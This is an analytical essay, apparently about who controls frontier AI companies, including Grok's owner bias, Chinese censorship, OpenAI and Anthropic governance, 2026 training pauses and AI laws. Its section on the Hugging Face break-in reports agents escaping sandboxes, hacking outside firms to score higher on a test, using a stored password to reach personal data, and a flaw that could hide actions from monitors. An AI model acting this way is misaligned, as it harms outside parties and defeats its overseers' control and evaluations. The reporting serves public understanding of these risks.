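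That same week, users of the new Grok 4 saw it search for Musk's posts before it answered questions on immigration, abortion or the war in Gaza. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced the searches and found no instruction that called for them. He suspected that Grok looked up Musk's views because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed Grok's instructions. A model may therefore favour its owner's views even if nobody has told it to, so an investigator who finds such a bias can't assume that someone planned it.

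All of this came out because Grok answers in public and displays some of its reasoning. Even so, by xAI's own account, one employee could, without anyone's approval, change what a widely used chatbot told people. *AI Integrity* points out that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations and could disappear with autonomous AI. Musk could change Grok's answers overnight, whereas a newspaper owner who wants a new political stance has to find editors willing to follow it, and some may resign.

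### Chatbots that follow a government's line

Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama each refused less than 3 percent. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The center also promotes American AI, so it had an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with Pan and Xu's findings.

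A government can influence a chatbot without giving its developer an order. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media in the text that developers use for training. They also found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. If state media partly cause this difference, a government that controls its press can also affect the answers of foreign models.

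The American government has tried to steer models through its purchases. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Officials decide what counts as neutral, so a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to please them, even if a government may reasonably refuse to pay for a biased product. The order is far milder than China's rules, which apply to what the public can use as well as what the state buys.

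### What OpenAI's founders wrote about one another

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed private messages about who should control AGI. In September 2017 the founders were discussing how to add a for-profit company to the nonprofit. Musk wanted initial control, which he said would change quickly. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, replied that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI was meant to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and said it was a bad idea to let him become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive so much, and how this related to his political goals. Musk broke off the talks and left the board in February 2018.

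Brockman also thought about money, asking himself in his private notes that autumn what would take him to $1 billion. Such documents are better evidence of motive than later testimony because they were not written for a court. However, lawyers on both sides chose which ones to emphasise. The documents show that the founders feared one person controlling AGI and suspected one another of wanting that control, but not that any of them planned to seize power.

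According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk accused Altman and Brockman at the trial of betraying a shared vision of OpenAI as a nonprofit, and Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to help his own AI company. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give the nonprofit up to $150 billion (Ruwitch, 2026).

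On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). As The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* emphasises, the court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. DW reports that the judge thought he would find this difficult, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

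The suit was a poor check on OpenAI's leaders. It came years after the events, and the man who brought it was one of the few people with both a possible claim and the money to pursue it. He also owned a competitor that stood to gain if he won.

### OpenAI's board and the five days in November

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal power over the chief executive, Sam Altman, and owed no duty to maximise investors' profits. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and would have lost the sale if the company had collapsed. Altman returned within five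 days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

Sutskever later testified in Musk's suit that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. The board did not publish its evidence, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a decision nobody had explained. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require it. The board was thus not trying to stop a dangerous product, but it would have faced the same threat from staff and Microsoft if it had been.

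In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release. But when the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the foundation could hardly correct that board.

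The legal duty to serve a public purpose is also hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so members of the public cannot sue even though the purpose is meant to help them.

### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic divides control between outsiders and founders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, so it could install a majority willing to dismiss Dario Amodei. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are to be independent people with no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust has five seats, one of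 which was empty in October, and that its members include Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve.

The founders jointly hold another single share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the other three directors. New shares cannot dilute it. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide. If no majority of them agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Each founder owns about 3.2 percent of the class of shares sold to the public, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four people who together hold about 13 percent of that class can settle an ordinary shareholder vote.

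No founder can do this alone, but the seven have worked together for years and two are brother and sister, so they are less likely than strangers to check one another.

The trust could lose its power in a dispute with the founders. NPR reports that dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders entitled to vote. A single founder who sided with the trustees could therefore save it. Mowshowitz notes that the employees' support could decide the matter, because they receive special shares that let them vote on certain questions. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trust if the trust's side wanted to hold back a model for more tests. Anthropic's employees own shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so they too might lose money from a delay, as OpenAI's staff would have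 if their share sale had collapsed.

Trustees and directors also need someone to tell them about a problem. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

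The founders' share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust would then have much more influence, although Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. But if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, the founders will probably still be in charge.

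### When one person controls the votes

Founders of technology companies often keep control after selling shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Investors are sometimes more cautious than a company's leaders, although Anthropic presents its structure as protection from investors who might put profit before safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on the subject. Those shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's votes.

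Musk's AI company has even fewer internal checks. xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported. It then merged with SpaceX, whose stock-market listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times. Before the merger, SpaceX had told the American communications regulator that Musk held about 79 percent of its votes with about 42 percent of its shares. An owner with that much voting power chooses the directors who would have to dismiss him. Employees can still leave, and courts, regulators and customers can object. But governments could act quickly against Grok's image tool only because anyone could see its pictures on X, and outsiders would not see the output of a model that Musk used only inside the company.

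## When developers held back, and what it cost them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each held back a model or a training run in 2026, although none of them had a comfortable lead. Restraint is therefore possible under competition. But most of these delays were short, and outsiders can verify only some of the details.

| | Dates and length | Trigger | What continued | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
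| **Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public** | February to June, about four months | Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general use | Limited access for selected organisations; sales of other models | The release date, but not when Mythos was ready |
| **OpenAI pauses some training** | Two weeks in August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and early signs of what Astra could do | Other training and all sales | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
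| **OpenAI stops training and internal use of its best models** | 20 September to 1 October, 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Sales | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra** | From 28 September; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November | Researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour | Sales of earlier models | That the model is not on sale |
| **Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon** | From 30 September | Unclear | Other Gemini 4 releases | Who has access |
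| **Anthropic delays its next training run** | November to January, at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Smaller research projects and sales | Neither the old date nor the new one |
| **Anthropic waits before new models help build successors** | 14 days for each new frontier model | Fear that AI will improve itself without human control | Safety and security research | Nothing so far |

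Google's is the weakest case of a developer holding back. 9to5Google reported that Argon started with restricted access, but a company may limit a launch because it fears harm or because it is short of chips.

### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, which they worked through in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. According to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*, the agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to move through OpenAI's systems and reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher. METR later investigated, counted about 1,200 agents and found that some 700 had joined the attack.

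Other developers had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by Claude at three organisations, by Google's Gemini at three companies and by Meta's Muse at one. Google disclosed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes further failures, disclosed in Anthropic's prospectus, in which four models got out of their test environments for 10 to 34 hours at a time. One, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password, became an administrator of an outside company's system and opened someone's personal data.

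The companies responded differently. OpenAI paused part of its training, while Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. All three faced much the same competition, so rivalry alone can't explain why OpenAI stopped more than Google did. The seriousness of the accidents may explain part of the difference, since only OpenAI had hundreds of agents attacking together.

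OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to escape undetected by its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

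OpenAI set the conditions for ending this pause and judged whether it had met them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

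### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, eight days before OpenAI's second pause, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

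Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Today's models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first part, the outside evaluators.

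Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, he wrote two days later that competitive pressure within America could not justify recklessness, but that pacing did not mean stopping.

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He proposed a law and announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to Mynavi News (2026), Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if the results were not good enough by January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also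 paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic may not use a newly trained frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. Suppose a company finishes a model every 120 days, and each new model makes its research 20 percent faster. Over those 120 days, a 14-day wait would reduce its research output by about 2 percent, and a 90-day wait by 12.5 percent. Anthropic's own rule is therefore more a trial of the procedure than a real limit on the pace of research.

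OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits a few hours later and gave the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for them, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei and Altman agree that developers should have to show better safeguards before their models cross certain capability levels. But Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model, whereas OpenAI would rely on standards agreed among the developers. OpenAI's proposal leaves out enforcement, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it also doesn't say where the first limit should be.

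### Marketing, a cartel or real caution

The newsletter Tech Trenches treats the delay as marketing. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or will see the training start in January. The news was also five weeks old, since Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches adds that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it can't prove that anyone planned this. The timing is weak evidence, because a company that launches products as often as Anthropic does would find it hard to publish anything far from a launch.

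Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false prospectus would carry legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it wanted to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, whereas Amodei's essay also cited better alignment and a higher standard of safety. A company with no interest in public safety would also delay a training run if it feared that someone would steal the result.

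David Sacks made a different charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it used fear to win rules that would favour it and keep competitors out. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere to him after years of judging corporate claims. But Anthropic could be sincere and still gain from the rules, as with the AI leaders' other calls for regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about the November essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his argument that established companies would write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei said nothing about who would control the regulator.

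Parts of Amodei's plan would favour large companies, which can more easily afford audits and resident evaluators. The law would apply only at or near the frontier, so newcomers would become subject to it just as they were catching up, when the leaders would most like to see them slowed. The proposed waiting period, by contrast, would most burden the developer whose AI contributes most to its research, which may well be Anthropic. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August.

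### What the delays cost

Anthropic's longest delay apparently did not hurt its sales. Amodei, quoted by Tech Trenches, says that by holding Mythos back from February to June, the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-market report. Revenue might have grown faster if Mythos had been on general sale. The restriction partly failed, because an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

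Growth slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter, after Anthropic had released its strongest models. Mowshowitz's possible explanations are that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, that demand may be seasonal, and that there were problems with data retention for Claude Fable. Most of these concern product quality rather than caution.

A pause in training costs a company little at first, because customers pay for models that already exist. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, which included its August pause and nearly all of the September one. If Anthropic loses customers because of its delay, it will probably lose them in 2027, when its next model comes out late.

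Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By his estimate, they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so six weeks would be 12 to 23 percent of such a lead. The loss may be smaller, since Anthropic's smaller projects continue and it can start in January with more chips and better methods. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a similar effect in its model, where a developer that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power delays the takeoff by only four months, from 18 to 22, because its stock of chips keeps growing.

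It is hard to tell from Anthropic's share price how investors judged the delay. On 30 November the shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the index company MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy. There were also rumours of strong November sales and reports of a coming announcement on encryption. Amodei's essay included good commercial news too, since he wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from others. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

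*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German report, concludes that no outsider can tell which factor moved the price, and the shares slipped the next day. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors reward caution, though they are unlikely to have thought the delay very expensive. In September, by contrast, shares in AI companies had fallen on the first trading day after Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, perhaps because a general slowdown would also reduce orders for chips and data centres. Other possible causes include the public warnings by AI researchers in the same week.

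### Did competitors slow down too?

Some models, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, predict that a rival will also slow down once it has caught up. The release dates show little sign of this. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI had stopped training its best models. Google knew from the prospectus of 26 October that Anthropic had delayed its next run, and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", one of the developments that had alarmed Amodei.

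Release dates are a poor measure of speed, though, because developers trained these models before they could respond to a competitor's pause. A better test would be whether Google and OpenAI delay their next large training runs, but outsiders would learn of a delay only if the companies told them. Even similar delays would not prove much, because two companies can slow down around the same time without reacting to each other. OpenAI's pauses, for example, followed its own accidents.

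OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day, though it gave up far less by doing so than it would have by delaying training. Amodei calls this kind of copying a "race to the top" and says he encourages it through recruitment. He says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in it. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, likes the idea but warns that applicants may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic sets its example by racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

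### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising four layers of safety controls and audits. A company that broke the promise would be embarrassed and might have trouble with customers or officials who had relied on it. An audit could also reveal a neglected safeguard before the neglect caused harm.

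The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so a signatory gains as much from finishing first as it did before. Nvidia, which sells chips to the other signatories, would lose sales if they slowed down by buying fewer. The Associated Press reported that Trump intended to name someone to oversee the accord, but an overseer who couldn't impose penalties could rely only on publicity and the government's informal influence.

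### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could reduce the gain from racing in secret, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Embedded evaluators could also check the dates that Anthropic's critics can't, including the January start and the 14-day wait, but Anthropic has not said that anyone will check them.

The first results are mixed. METR worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's competitors and Congress could not have obtained this finding alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly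 because both have trade secrets to protect.

Evaluators can report what they find, but they can't order a company to stop, and they can't easily compare one company's progress with another's. OpenAI has offered to publish its perplexity figures for this purpose, and Amodei welcomed the idea. But Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between developers and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable.

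### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

The most direct solution is for rivals to agree to postpone their products, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and such an agreement would limit supply. Customers who lost money could sue for three times their damages. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

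Citing public safety might not protect the companies. In 1978 engineers defended their rule against competing on price before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this defence and said that Congress, not the profession, would have to decide whether competition was harmful. European regulators are also strict. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

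These cases still allow developers to hold back. A developer may slow down on its own, even if it does so because it expects others to follow. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need nothing more, provided they can see one another's progress. Rivals may also develop common safety standards, which carry less legal risk than an agreement on dates. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should work on such standards while legislators prepare a law. A government could remove most of the legal risk by imposing the limit itself, since a company that obeys a law has not conspired with its rivals. No agreement among developers to slow down is public, so courts have had none to rule on.

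### What the existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic had sales of roughly $35 billion in the year to September, which would make its maximum fine about $1 billion. At October's rate, its sales reached that amount in less than five days, so a ban from the European market would probably worry the company more than a fine.

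California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can now act against a company that breaks its own published rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue in October. The law lets companies write these rules themselves. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he worries that developers will give regulators one version and follow another.

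New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot yet have enforced it. Illinois has also passed AI laws, and a company that sells throughout the country has to comply with the laws of all these states. It is hard to judge any of these laws by their enforcement so far, since even California's had been in force for only eleven months when Anthropic announced its delay.

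The European, California and New York laws penalize some kinds of carelessness, but they do not limit how fast a developer may advance or reduce the reward for arriving first. Amodei's proposed waiting period would reduce that reward directly, and because it would bind every American frontier developer, none of them would lose ground to the others by obeying. It would not bind Chinese developers, which is why he also wants tighter controls on chip exports.

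Anthropic had asked Congress for something weaker a few weeks earlier. Politico reported in October that the company was promoting a draft bill, and Tech Trenches describes its terms. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise that part, and Amodei wrote in November that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. His essay did not name a bill or a sponsor for the speed limit.
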